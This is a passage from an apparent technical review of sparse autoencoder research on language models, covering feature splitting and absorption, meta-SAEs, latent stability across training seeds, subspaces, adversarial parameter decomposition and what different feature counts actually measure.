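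For Gemma 2, Leask and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.4 because the error in that model began to rise at lower similarities. One possible reason is that Gemma's latents overlap with several old latents at once. If a latent is equally similar to three perpendicular old directions, the calculation above puts the crossover at $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$. The share of novel latents at a threshold of 0.7 in one model cannot be compared with the share at 0.4 in another.

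Leask and colleagues checked over a range of thresholds that similarity predicts whether adding a latent raises or lowers the error. In the smallest pair of dictionaries, 95% of the latents that raise the error are above the 0.7 threshold, but only 69% of those that lower it are below, so the threshold misclassifies the other 31%. When two dictionaries are the same size, about 94% of the latents in one have a match above 0.7 in the other, so around 6% would count as novel even with no change in width.

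Novel latents exist regardless of these details. The "make sure" latent falls below both thresholds, and hundreds of others lower the error when added. But we can't use the threshold to tell when a model has run out of new features. GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream has room for more than $10^{100}$ directions with pairwise similarity below 0.7, so a dictionary could keep gaining "novel" latents at any size we could build.

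Bussmann and Leask also built a dictionary from novel latents alone. They started with the 768 latents of the smallest SAE and went through the larger ones in order, keeping only latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything already selected. Of the 97,536 latents in the seven dictionaries up to 49,152, they kept 40,214. After some retraining, the combined SAE had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304 latents. However, the combined SAEs use many more latents per token. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of about that size. The 57,000 latents that the researchers left out still have a use, because these finer latents keep L0 low.

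### Taking latents apart with a second autoencoder

If large dictionaries contain compositions, we should be able to break their latents into simpler parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE. They used all 49,152 directions from one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE has 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and represents each direction with about four of them.

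The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The latents share a great deal of structure. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance of their directions, while the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random direction in the same space, by a rough calculation.

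Another experiment tested whether the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents match the description of the latent itself. A language model read the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and had to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. However, the four wrong options were random latents. The descriptions "scientist", "Germany" and "famous" are enough to distinguish Einstein from an unrelated topic such as rugby, but they also fit Max Planck, so the result doesn't show that the descriptions can separate similar latents.

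Many meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar latent direction from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly worse. So the large dictionary's latents consist partly of directions that a smaller dictionary learns from the model itself. This is good evidence that many of the large dictionary's latents are not atomic.

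It is weaker evidence about how many latents are compositions. Eleven latents for different aspects of San Francisco would probably share a meta-latent too, because they all contain the direction for the city, so the 55% also includes ordinary splitting. The other 45% might be what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists, or it might be detail that a larger meta-SAE would capture.

### The mix in very large dictionaries

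The largest dictionary in these experiments has 98,304 latents, and Leask and colleagues note that they did not study any as large as those trained on Claude. We know that new concepts and finer divisions of existing ones both appear at 34 million latents, but we don't know in what proportion.

In the San Francisco example, the number of latents grew elevenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, and the number of alive latents in the whole dictionary grew by about the same factor. If everything in the smallest dictionary had split that much, hardly any latents would have been left for earthquakes and rare elements. The larger dictionaries do have such latents, so other parts of the dictionary must have split less. We can't tell how much less from a single example chosen because it illustrates splitting well.

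The allocation model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* doesn't determine the proportion either, because its exponents are unknown for real networks. Even a continuous feature may stop gaining latents as the dictionary grows. In the discussion under the stitching post, one of the researchers reported that the smallest GPT-2 dictionary had a single latent for weekdays, which split in the dictionary with 49,152 latents into latents for individual days and a few that covered several days.

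Bereska and colleagues found that the measured number of features in a small network can stop growing as the dictionary gets larger. They trained networks of 64 neurons on three simple logical tasks, which limits how many meaningful features there can be. Their SAEs had between half and 16 times as many latents as the network had neurons. The number of features levelled off when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a penalty ten times weaker, it kept rising at every size they tried, which they attribute to splitting. With an extremely strong penalty, the features disappeared. The plateau is encouraging, but the researchers knew roughly what to expect. In a language model, they would have to decide which penalty was right before they could trust the number they got.

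### Scores that improve and scores that get worse

Dictionary size also affects how well an SAE performs at particular tasks. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, using seven designs and a range of L0 values. Most of their analysis concerns layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

In every design, wider SAEs generally scored higher on automated interpretability and on "loss recovered", the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. From these two scores alone, we would conclude that wider is better.

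Removing an unwanted concept, however, became harder with larger dictionaries. In the test that tries to make a classifier ignore gender by switching off the 20 most relevant latents, most designs did worse as they got wider. Because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary, Karvonen and colleagues also tried switching off different numbers of latents, and the decline persisted in most designs. They suggest that splitting or absorption had spread the concept over more latents, but Chanin's doubts about this test make the result weak evidence by itself.

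They also measured absorption directly, using the first letters of words. They first train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations to recognize, say, words that start with S. The probe gives a direction $p$ for this property. They then find the single latent that best predicts the letter. If adding a second latent raises the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, by more than 0.03, they count it as a "main" latent too. They keep adding latents by the same rule, up to ten.

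On a word that the probe classifies correctly, the main latents should supply all of the S direction that is present in the activation. If they supply less, the other latents may be making up the difference. With $a_i$ for the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its direction at unit length, the absorption score for that word is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p} ,$$

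where "other" includes only latents that contribute positively. The score is zero if the main latents fall short of nothing, and the final result is the average over all correctly classified words.

In the idealized pair of latents from the previous section, the general latent supplies $1 - \delta$ of the S direction on "short" and the latent for "short" supplies $\delta$, so the formula gives a score of exactly $\delta$. In real cases, some of the score may come from chance overlaps, because the standard settings include every other latent that has any positive overlap with $p$. The rule for main latents can also make the formula count splitting as absorption. If "starts with S" split evenly into a hundred latents, each would improve the prediction too little to qualify as a main latent, and the formula would count nearly all of them as absorbing.

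Absorption got worse with width in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE consists of several nested dictionaries, each containing all the latents of the smaller ones. The smallest is trained to reconstruct the activations on its own. If one of its general latents stopped firing on "short" because a specific latent in a larger dictionary covered that word, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct "short" badly, so training discourages this.

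Matryoshka SAEs also generally got better at removing the unwanted concept as they got wider, while most other designs got worse. Their reconstruction was slightly worse at the same L0. Their advantage was clearest at L0 values between 40 and 200, and on the concept-removal test it did not appear in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Still, the results show that width alone does not determine what happens to a concept as the dictionary grows, since two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can divide it differently if their losses differ.

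Training time could explain part of the decline in the other designs. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens, so at equal L0 an average latent in the widest dictionaries was active on about a sixteenth as many tokens as one in the narrowest. Karvonen and colleagues found that many scores were most of the way to their final level after 50 million tokens, but they tested this only on dictionaries of 16,000 latents and warn that larger ones may need more tokens.

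### The same widening helps some layers more than others

All of these comparisons use one layer or a few. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they fitted a power law to the reconstruction error $L$ as a function of the number of latents $n$ at a given sparsity $k$:

$$L(n, k) = A(k)\, n^{-\alpha(k)} .$$

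A larger exponent $\alpha$ means extra latents help more. Gao and colleagues found an exponent of 0.181 at one layer of a GPT-4 model with 50 latents active, so each doubling of the dictionary lowers the error by about 12%. Zaher and colleagues found an exponent within about 0.03 of this at the same relative depth in Gemma, five-sixths of the way through the network. But the exponent varied across layers, starting high in the first layers, falling to a low point in the middle of the network, rising again until the five-sixths mark and then dropping.

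They relate these differences to the shape of the activations. Activation vectors don't fill the whole space, and near any point they may lie close to a flat or curved surface with far fewer dimensions. Layers with more curved surfaces gained less from wider dictionaries. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent. Because depth and curvature change together, they also tested predictions on blocks of layers left out of the fit. Each measure of shape they tried predicted these layers better than any formula based only on depth.

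One experiment used 150 artificial datasets whose dimension and curvature varied independently. Dimension mostly determined how fast the reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mostly determined how much error was left at the largest size. SAEs reconstructed the flat datasets almost perfectly. A few straight directions can't follow a curved surface exactly, so adding latents can keep improving the approximation of the same surface.

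The main weakness is that the released SAEs weren't designed for this study. Most layers have only two widths, so the slope is estimated from only two points, and the amount of training varied with the width. The study also measures reconstruction error rather than what individual latents represent. It still casts doubt on comparisons between layers at a fixed width, because a dictionary of 65,000 latents could capture most of one layer's structure and much less of another's.

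### Penalizing splits during training

Since the usual loss doesn't discourage splitting, some researchers have added a term that does. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, look at how a latent behaves over a whole batch of inputs instead of one input at a time. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations over the batch, $j$ the latent whose direction is most similar, and $\rho_{ij}$ their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative. The extra penalty is the average over all latents of

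$$\rho_{ij}^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2 \right) .$$

Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on 100 inputs, so that $\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 = 10$. If it splits exactly into two latents that fire on 50 inputs each, each has a norm of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$, and the sum rises to 14.1. The similarity between the two is 1, so the penalty applies in full, whereas it is almost zero for a latent with no similar neighbour. An exact split therefore increases the loss with this penalty, but not the usual loss.

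Jin and colleagues tested this on SAEs with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The penalty reduced both splitting and absorption, with no loss in reconstruction or interpretability scores. Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both, but reconstructed less well. Absorption also fell in two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. Doubling the penalty's strength from the chosen value began to harm reconstruction.

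The method uses similar directions as a sign of redundancy, but this sign isn't always reliable. Latents for Monday and Tuesday may point in similar directions because both are weekdays, even if the model distinguishes between them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress such distinct features. Their mathematical guarantee against absorption also depends on a condition, which held in 88% of the pairs they checked.

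More than 99% of the 65,536 latents were still alive after the penalty reduced splitting, so the latents that no longer duplicated one another must have come to represent other things. Comparing only the number of alive latents would be unlikely to reveal that the penalty had changed what the latents represented.

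## What stays the same across training runs and methods

Researchers have some reason for choosing a dictionary's width, even if it is only their budget, but the random seed for training is arbitrary. A latent that appears with one seed and not with another is therefore a poor candidate for a unit of the model. Researchers have looked for something that recurs across training runs, and the main candidates are latents that reappear under new seeds, the subspaces that groups of latents span, and components of the network's weights.

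### Latents that return under a new seed

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents on Pythia 160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) would be unmatched after eight runs. So some latents must be far more likely to reappear than others.

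The overlap between seeds shrank when the dictionary was wider or more latents were active at once, and grew with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs. Many of the unmatched latents were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

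A larger study gives a more encouraging picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They took one SAE as the anchor and computed a reappearance rate for each of its latents, which is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a similar direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\bigl(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\bigr) \geq 0.7 \right\} .$$

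The average rate was about 75%. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8% and stayed there through 10 billion tokens.

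An average rate of 0.75 means that 75% of the anchor's latents have a match in a typical second SAE, so it is directly comparable to the 42% from Paulo and Belrose. The model and the width explain only part of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia 160M, and at layer 7, 57% of the latents were stable. Each stable latent returned in at least 95% of the runs, so the average rate must have been at least 54%. These SAEs were trained on the residual stream, while those of Paulo and Belrose were trained on the output of a feedforward block, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap depends on where in the model the activations come from.

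The matching rules also differ. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, and several latents may have the same partner. Paulo and Belrose match latents one to one and also require the encoder directions to agree, which can only lower the share of latents that count as matched. Whether latents may have the same partner hardly matters, since both teams tried the alternative and got almost the same result. There is still no standard rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity to the nearest latent, the share of latents for which this similarity exceeds 0.7, and the share that match under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule.

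### Stable latents do most of the work

To find out how much stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random stable latents in one test and four times as many unstable ones in another. They chose the larger number to compensate for unstable latents firing less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones). Switching off the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more than switching off the unstable ones, which barely affected either.

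Stable and unstable latents also differ in content. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents are often about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while descriptions of stable latents are more often about phrases and their function, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones.

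As a control, SAEs were also trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2, and few of their latents were stable. This supports the idea that stability reflects something in the trained model. Descriptions of the control latents could still score well for interpretability, so checking stability can help identify latents that only look meaningful, which an interpretability score might miss.

The number of stable latents is not necessarily the number of features in a model. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment at three widths on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The table shows some of their results for the smallest and largest widths, with the number of stable latents calculated from the share that were stable.

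| Model and layer | Stable share, 16,384 latents | Stable share, 65,536 latents | Number of stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 39% | 5,600 → 25,400 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 43% | 7,900 → 28,400 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 51% | 32% | 8,400 → 20,700 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 51% | 11,200 → 33,400 |

When the dictionary became four times as large, the stable share rose in some layers and fell in others, but the number of stable latents grew in all nine layers, by a factor of between 2.5 and 6. Some of the additional stable latents may represent features that the smaller dictionary missed. Others may be products of splitting or composition, because every run at a given width could split a latent in the same way. If every SAE with nine latents learned the same nine coloured shapes, all nine would have a reappearance rate of 1, even though a smaller dictionary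 would have six latents for the same data.

The share of latents that recur across runs also depends on $k$, the number active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m at each of three values of $k$. With $k = 64$, 64% of latents had a match in both of the other runs. The share was 56% with $k = 128$ and 3% with $k = 256$. Most latents at $k = 256$ were dead, but even among those that fired, the share was only about 16%.

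### When a match is a match

All these shares assume that two latents with similar directions are the same latent. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the latents fire. For stable latents at $k = 64$, the activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-closest latent in the other SAE was at most 0.03. So a stable latent's match is usually a real counterpart, not just a latent that happens to point roughly the same way.

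*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) applied a stricter test to SAEs for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution from the activations, ran the rest of the network and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the matched latent from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

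A short calculation shows how lenient the usual threshold of 0.7 is by comparison. Li also compared what two matched latents add to the activations at the layer where the SAE sits. With directions of unit length, the relative squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2 r c \rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the activations across inputs, and $r$ is the relative size of the second latent's activations. The value of $r$ that makes this smallest is $c\rho$, which leaves a difference of $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Two latents with $c = 0.7$ that fire in exact proportion ($\rho = 1$) therefore still differ by at least 0.51, twice Li's limit. To stay within the limit, they need $c\rho \geq 0.87$. This comparison at the layer predicted the outcome of the full test incorrectly for at most 1.3% of pairs.

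Identical training data may also make the published shares too high. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes latents easier to match, and that these experiments don't show how many would still match if the data were reshuffled.

### The case for making consistency a goal

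Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should make consistency between runs a goal of SAE training and report it routinely. If the latents change from run to run, other researchers can't replicate findings about them, and someone has to reinterpret the whole dictionary after each run. Consistency would also give outsiders some reason to trust descriptions of latents that a company trained on private data. Many uses of SAEs, such as removing a concept by switching off its latent, already assume that the latent is more than an accident of one run.

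Song and colleagues argue that good training already achieves much of the consistency that others think is out of reach. They match latents one to one and average the cosine similarities of the pairs, ignoring signs. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached an average of about 0.80. This is compatible with the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, because that figure is the share of latents above a similarity threshold, and because Song and colleagues selected the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Latents that fired often were much more consistent than rare ones, with average similarities ranging from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

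Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while the other two teams found the reverse. One possible reason is that the ReLU SAEs in the first study had many very rare latents, which lower the average consistency of the whole dictionary. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of the latents in a ReLU SAE were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off between stability and reconstruction. They pooled latents from many runs, kept those that recurred most and briefly retrained the resulting SAE, which reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

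Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose that no two different combinations of at most $k$ latents produce the same vector, which mathematicians call the spark condition. If two dictionaries of the same size both meet this condition and both reconstruct a suitable set of data exactly, they must be identical except for the order and scale of their latents. The set of data in the theorem has

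$$k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples for $m$ latents. For 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, that is more than $10^{360}$. In practice much less data may be enough, but real SAEs also don't reconstruct exactly.

A more basic limitation for counting is that the theorem compares only dictionaries of the same size, so it gives no reason to prefer one size to another. The spark condition also rules out exact splits by assumption, because two latents with the same direction can produce the same vector.

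Artificial tests suggest that consistency might still help identify the right dictionary size, by training dictionaries of many sizes and finding the size at which the runs agree most. In one test, SAEs with 160 latents learned from data with only 80 true features. The best 80 latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs over all 160 latents was only 0.77, because different runs used the spare latents differently. When the dictionary was much too small, with 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity between runs was 0.60. In a smaller test with equal numbers of latents and features, TopK SAEs reached about 0.97.

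Real models don't show such a clear peak. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share was highest at the middle width in two layers of Pythia, but at one end of the tested range in the other seven. Song and colleagues suggest that this happens because words and concepts in real text vary enormously in frequency, and SAEs give frequent ones a disproportionate share of their latents. A single dictionary can then have more latents than it needs for common concepts and too few for rare ones, so no width is right for both.

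Consistency alone is also weak evidence of correctness. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives essentially the same answer every time, but few researchers would consider its directions to be the features of a language model. A unit for counting has to correspond to something in the network as well as be consistent.

### Subspaces

When a latent from one training run has no match in another, the second run's dictionary may still cover the same part of the activation space with other latents, just as two different sets of four compass directions can reconstruct the same circle. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between seeds is of this kind.

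Their first piece of evidence is the effective rank of the unstable latents, which measures how many dimensions their directions occupy. They form a matrix from the directions and compute its singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$, which measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. With $q_k = s_k / \sum_j s_j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Bigr) .$$

If a set of latents extends equally along ten axes and not at all along the others, its effective rank is 10. In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the effective rank was about 500 (65%) for unstable latents and about 620 (81%) for equally large sets of stable ones. For latents with a reappearance rate of at most 1%, it was 59% of the dimensions. The unstable latents therefore occupy a smaller region than the stable ones, but its effective rank is still more than half the number of dimensions.

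The region also recurs across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main axes of the unstable latents in one run captured the unstable latents of another run almost as well as those of the same run. Some agreement is expected, since even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of a typical direction in this space. Better evidence is that a classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

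An experiment with artificial data shows that features in a shared subspace can be hard to recover individually. The researchers created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25.

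Different axes within the plane can't by themselves explain why the rate was as low as 0.25. With four evenly spaced latents, every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.707, which counts as a match. The learned latents must have been very unevenly spread or pointed partly out of the plane. In a subspace of hundreds of dimensions, by contrast, two sets of axes can easily have no close matches. Gerasimov and colleagues say their experiment demonstrates one possible mechanism and does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

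Using a subspace as the unit loses information about individual features. The artificial plane has two dimensions but contains 20 features, so we can't infer the number of features from its dimension. We also can't tell from the plane which feature is present on a given input, or what each one means. The researchers partly recovered the 20 features by grouping what the SAEs had failed to reconstruct, but they had to give the grouping algorithm the number of features, which someone trying to count the features in a real model wouldn't know.

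Smaller subspaces with a clear meaning might be more useful. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for coherent groups of latents instead of single directions, since a continuous feature such as the year is often spread over many latents. A researcher could then count the year as one unit, however many latents represent it. But the researcher would need a rule for deciding which latents belong together, since months, years and times of day could form one group or three.

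### Dividing up the weights

Both latents and subspaces describe activations, which are the results of a network's computations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights that perform them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a version called adversarial parameter decomposition and apply it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

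$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how far the input extends in the direction $v_c$ and writes the result in the direction $u_c$. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). One penalty in the training loss keeps these importances low, so that only a few subcomponents count as necessary for any one token.

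Training tests the importances by ablation. It may multiply a subcomponent with importance $g$ by any number between $g$ and 1, so a removable subcomponent can be off, on or anything in between. The model's output should stay nearly the same for any combination of these values across subcomponents. Training tries random combinations as well as ones that an adversarial optimizer selects to change the output as much as possible.

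This discourages splitting. Suppose one subcomponent handles all French text, and we replace it with two identical copies, marking one as necessary for French news and the other for French fiction. The corresponding exact split in an SAE would not increase the loss. Here, however, the test may leave the fiction copy on while the model reads a news story, and the two copies together then produce twice the correct result. Halving each copy's strength would correct this, but both copies would then be necessary for every French token, doubling the importance penalty.

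A subcomponent can still be split where the weights themselves can be divided to match. If French news and French fiction produce activations in different enough directions, we may be able to write $v$ as $v_1 + v_2$, where $v_1$ picks up nothing from fiction and $v_2$ nothing from news. Each part then has no effect on the other's tokens and can safely be left on. Another penalty is lower after this split, because it grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. A subcomponent that is fully important on 100 tokens contributes $100 \log_2 101 \approx 666$ to the sum behind this penalty, while two that are each fully important on 50 tokens contribute $2 \times 50 \log_2 51 \approx 567$ in total. Bushnaq and colleagues added the penalty to separate unrelated computations that happen to share a subcomponent.

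### A count that stays flat

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of subcomponents available to the method. Their main decomposition had 38,912 available, and they also tried half, twice and four times as many. In all four cases, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were alive, meaning active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction quality also stayed about the same. They report the same pattern for every other model they have decomposed, including toy models with known mechanisms. For transcoders on the same model as the main decomposition, by contrast, the number of alive latents rose almost in proportion to dictionary size between about 4,000 and 32,000.

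No SAE count discussed so far has been this steady in a language model. This steadiness is good evidence that available capacity doesn't determine the number of subcomponents. Whether the subcomponents are countable units is less certain.

To test whether different runs find the same subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues looked up each subcomponent's closest counterpart in a run with another seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the $u$ directions and 0.52 for the $v$ directions, well above the 0.13 for untrained subcomponents but far from 1. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type, although transcoders trained on the model's final output scored only 0.44 and 0.35. Latents from the usual transcoders are thus more reproducible than subcomponents from parameter decomposition, even though the number of subcomponents is stable and the number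 of latents is not.

The number of subcomponents might stay the same even when the subcomponents themselves change, just as the dimension of a space doesn't depend on the choice of axes. A theorem guarantees this for dimensions, but no such theorem is known for subcomponents, so the evidence for a fixed number is that it stayed flat in experiments. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. They think there may be a space of equally good ones, and they consider faithfulness to the network's computations more important than agreement between seeds.

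Their direct check for splitting is also less conclusive than it looks. They measured what share of the parts of a smaller decomposition had more than one match in a larger one, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. The share was 57% for the latents in a small transcoder but only 2.7% for the subcomponents in the smallest parameter decomposition. However, subcomponents from different runs are not very similar in general, so many may have had no match at all. The low share could mean that subcomponents don't split, or that they change too much between runs for the pieces to count as matches.

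The number itself depends on several choices:

- **The threshold for being alive.** By another definition, an average importance above one in a million, the main decomposition has 9,972 alive subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues note that many subcomponents have tiny activations that mean nothing, which makes it hard to choose a cutoff based on how often they fire.
- **The penalties.** The weight of the importance penalty is one of the most sensitive settings. If the penalty on frequent use is too weak, the method tends to find fewer subcomponents that each do several unrelated things. The experiment with four capacities does not test what happens to the count when these weights change.
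- **The grouping.** A mechanism may need several subcomponents in different weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a way to merge subcomponents into larger components, but the number of components depends on a setting, $\alpha$, that they did not tune carefully. With 10,000 groups, two equally common subcomponents that are important together half the time would merge if $\alpha$ were 5 but not if it were 10.

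Shi and colleagues point out that the ablation test, which is supposed to prevent arbitrary splits, is also only partly satisfied. An adversarial optimizer searching for a damaging combination changed the model's predictions moderately after 20 steps (a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original), but after 320 steps the divergence was 40. Complete robustness may not be desirable, because an optimizer with enough steps can exploit random noise in parts of the network that hardly matter, but Bushnaq and colleagues have no principled way to decide how much robustness is enough. The method is also untested on larger models such as the Gemma 2 family, which have ten to a thousand times as many parameters.

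Even a perfect count of subcomponents would measure something different from a count of features, because one subcomponent might respond to many properties of the text, or many might work on the same property. In the decomposed model, 3,709 subcomponents are alive in the first layer and only 848 in the second (by the definition that gives 9,972 in total). This may well reflect a real difference in how the two layers compute, but it would not show that the first represents four times as many things.

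## What a feature count measures

Counts of latents automatically pass the standard test of meaningfulness. To pass the extended test, a count must also stay the same when we rewrite the dictionary without changing what the SAE reconstructs. The table shows how these rewrites affect four common counts. It omits reordering and rescaling because they change none of the four.

| Change to the dictionary | Alive latents | Latents about a topic | L0 | Effective features |
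|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding dead latents | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Duplication | Rises | Rises if the latent is on the topic | Rises | Rises |
| Exact split | Rises | Rises if the latent is on the topic | Same | Rises |
| Composition | Usually rises | Can change | Falls | Can change |
| Absorption | Same | Can change | Falls | Can change |
| Change of basis | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

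### Alive latents

Counting only alive latents is better than reporting the width, but every duplication or exact split still adds to the total. This count measures how much of the dictionary is in use on a given body of text. It can help compare training methods, since dead latents waste memory and computation, but it does not estimate the number of underlying features.

The count also depends on how often a latent must fire to be considered alive. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) examines an SAE with 8,192 latents, trained on a transformer that models patients' disease histories. Of these, 480 never fire and another 545 fire fewer than ten times, so 7,712 latents are alive if one activation is enough and 7,167 if ten are required.

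The amount of text matters for the same reason. If a latent fires independently on one token in 10 million, it has a 63% chance of appearing alive in a sample of 10 million tokens and a 10% chance in a sample of one million.

### Latents about a topic

Suppose a dictionary has 30 latents about chemistry and 20 about law. If we split each law latent exactly in two, law has 40 latents, more than chemistry, although the reconstructions are the same. Composition causes a different problem, because a latent for patents on chemical compounds belongs to both topics.

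Redundant latents also occur in practice. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "bundles" of latents for the grammatical number of nouns and verbs that behaved almost identically. Removing the redundant ones, according to the paper, would require a mathematical way to determine whether the next layer's weights allow the model to distinguish two similar directions. Such a method would base the count on a fact about the network, as Frege's condition requires, but nobody has one yet.

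The design of the SAE also affects the count. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selects latents that are active on at least 90% of a task's examples, which gave between 4 and 78 latents depending on the task and the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs had the most for three of the four tasks, but the paper does not take this as evidence that they capture the tasks better, because activation patterns and sparsity differ between designs. It relies instead on switching latents off and measuring the effect on performance.

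A list of concepts fixed in advance gives a better count. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements had their own latent. If the latent for gold splits into one for jewellery and one for mining, gold still counts once. The total can't exceed the number of elements.

### L0

L0 is the only one of the four counts that an exact split leaves unchanged, because only one of the new latents fires on each input. But the researcher largely determines L0. *Sparse but Wrong* points out that TopK SAEs set it directly, and designs with a sparsity penalty set it through the penalty's coefficient. If someone trains a TopK SAE with $k = 64$ and reports an L0 of 64, we learn nothing about the model from that figure.

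*Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 has a correct value, which would make it more informative. In one experiment, artificial data contained 50 features, with an average of 11 present at a time. SAEs recovered the features when L0 was 11, but mixed them together when it was 5 or 18. Reconstruction error couldn't have revealed the mixing. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary made of the true features.

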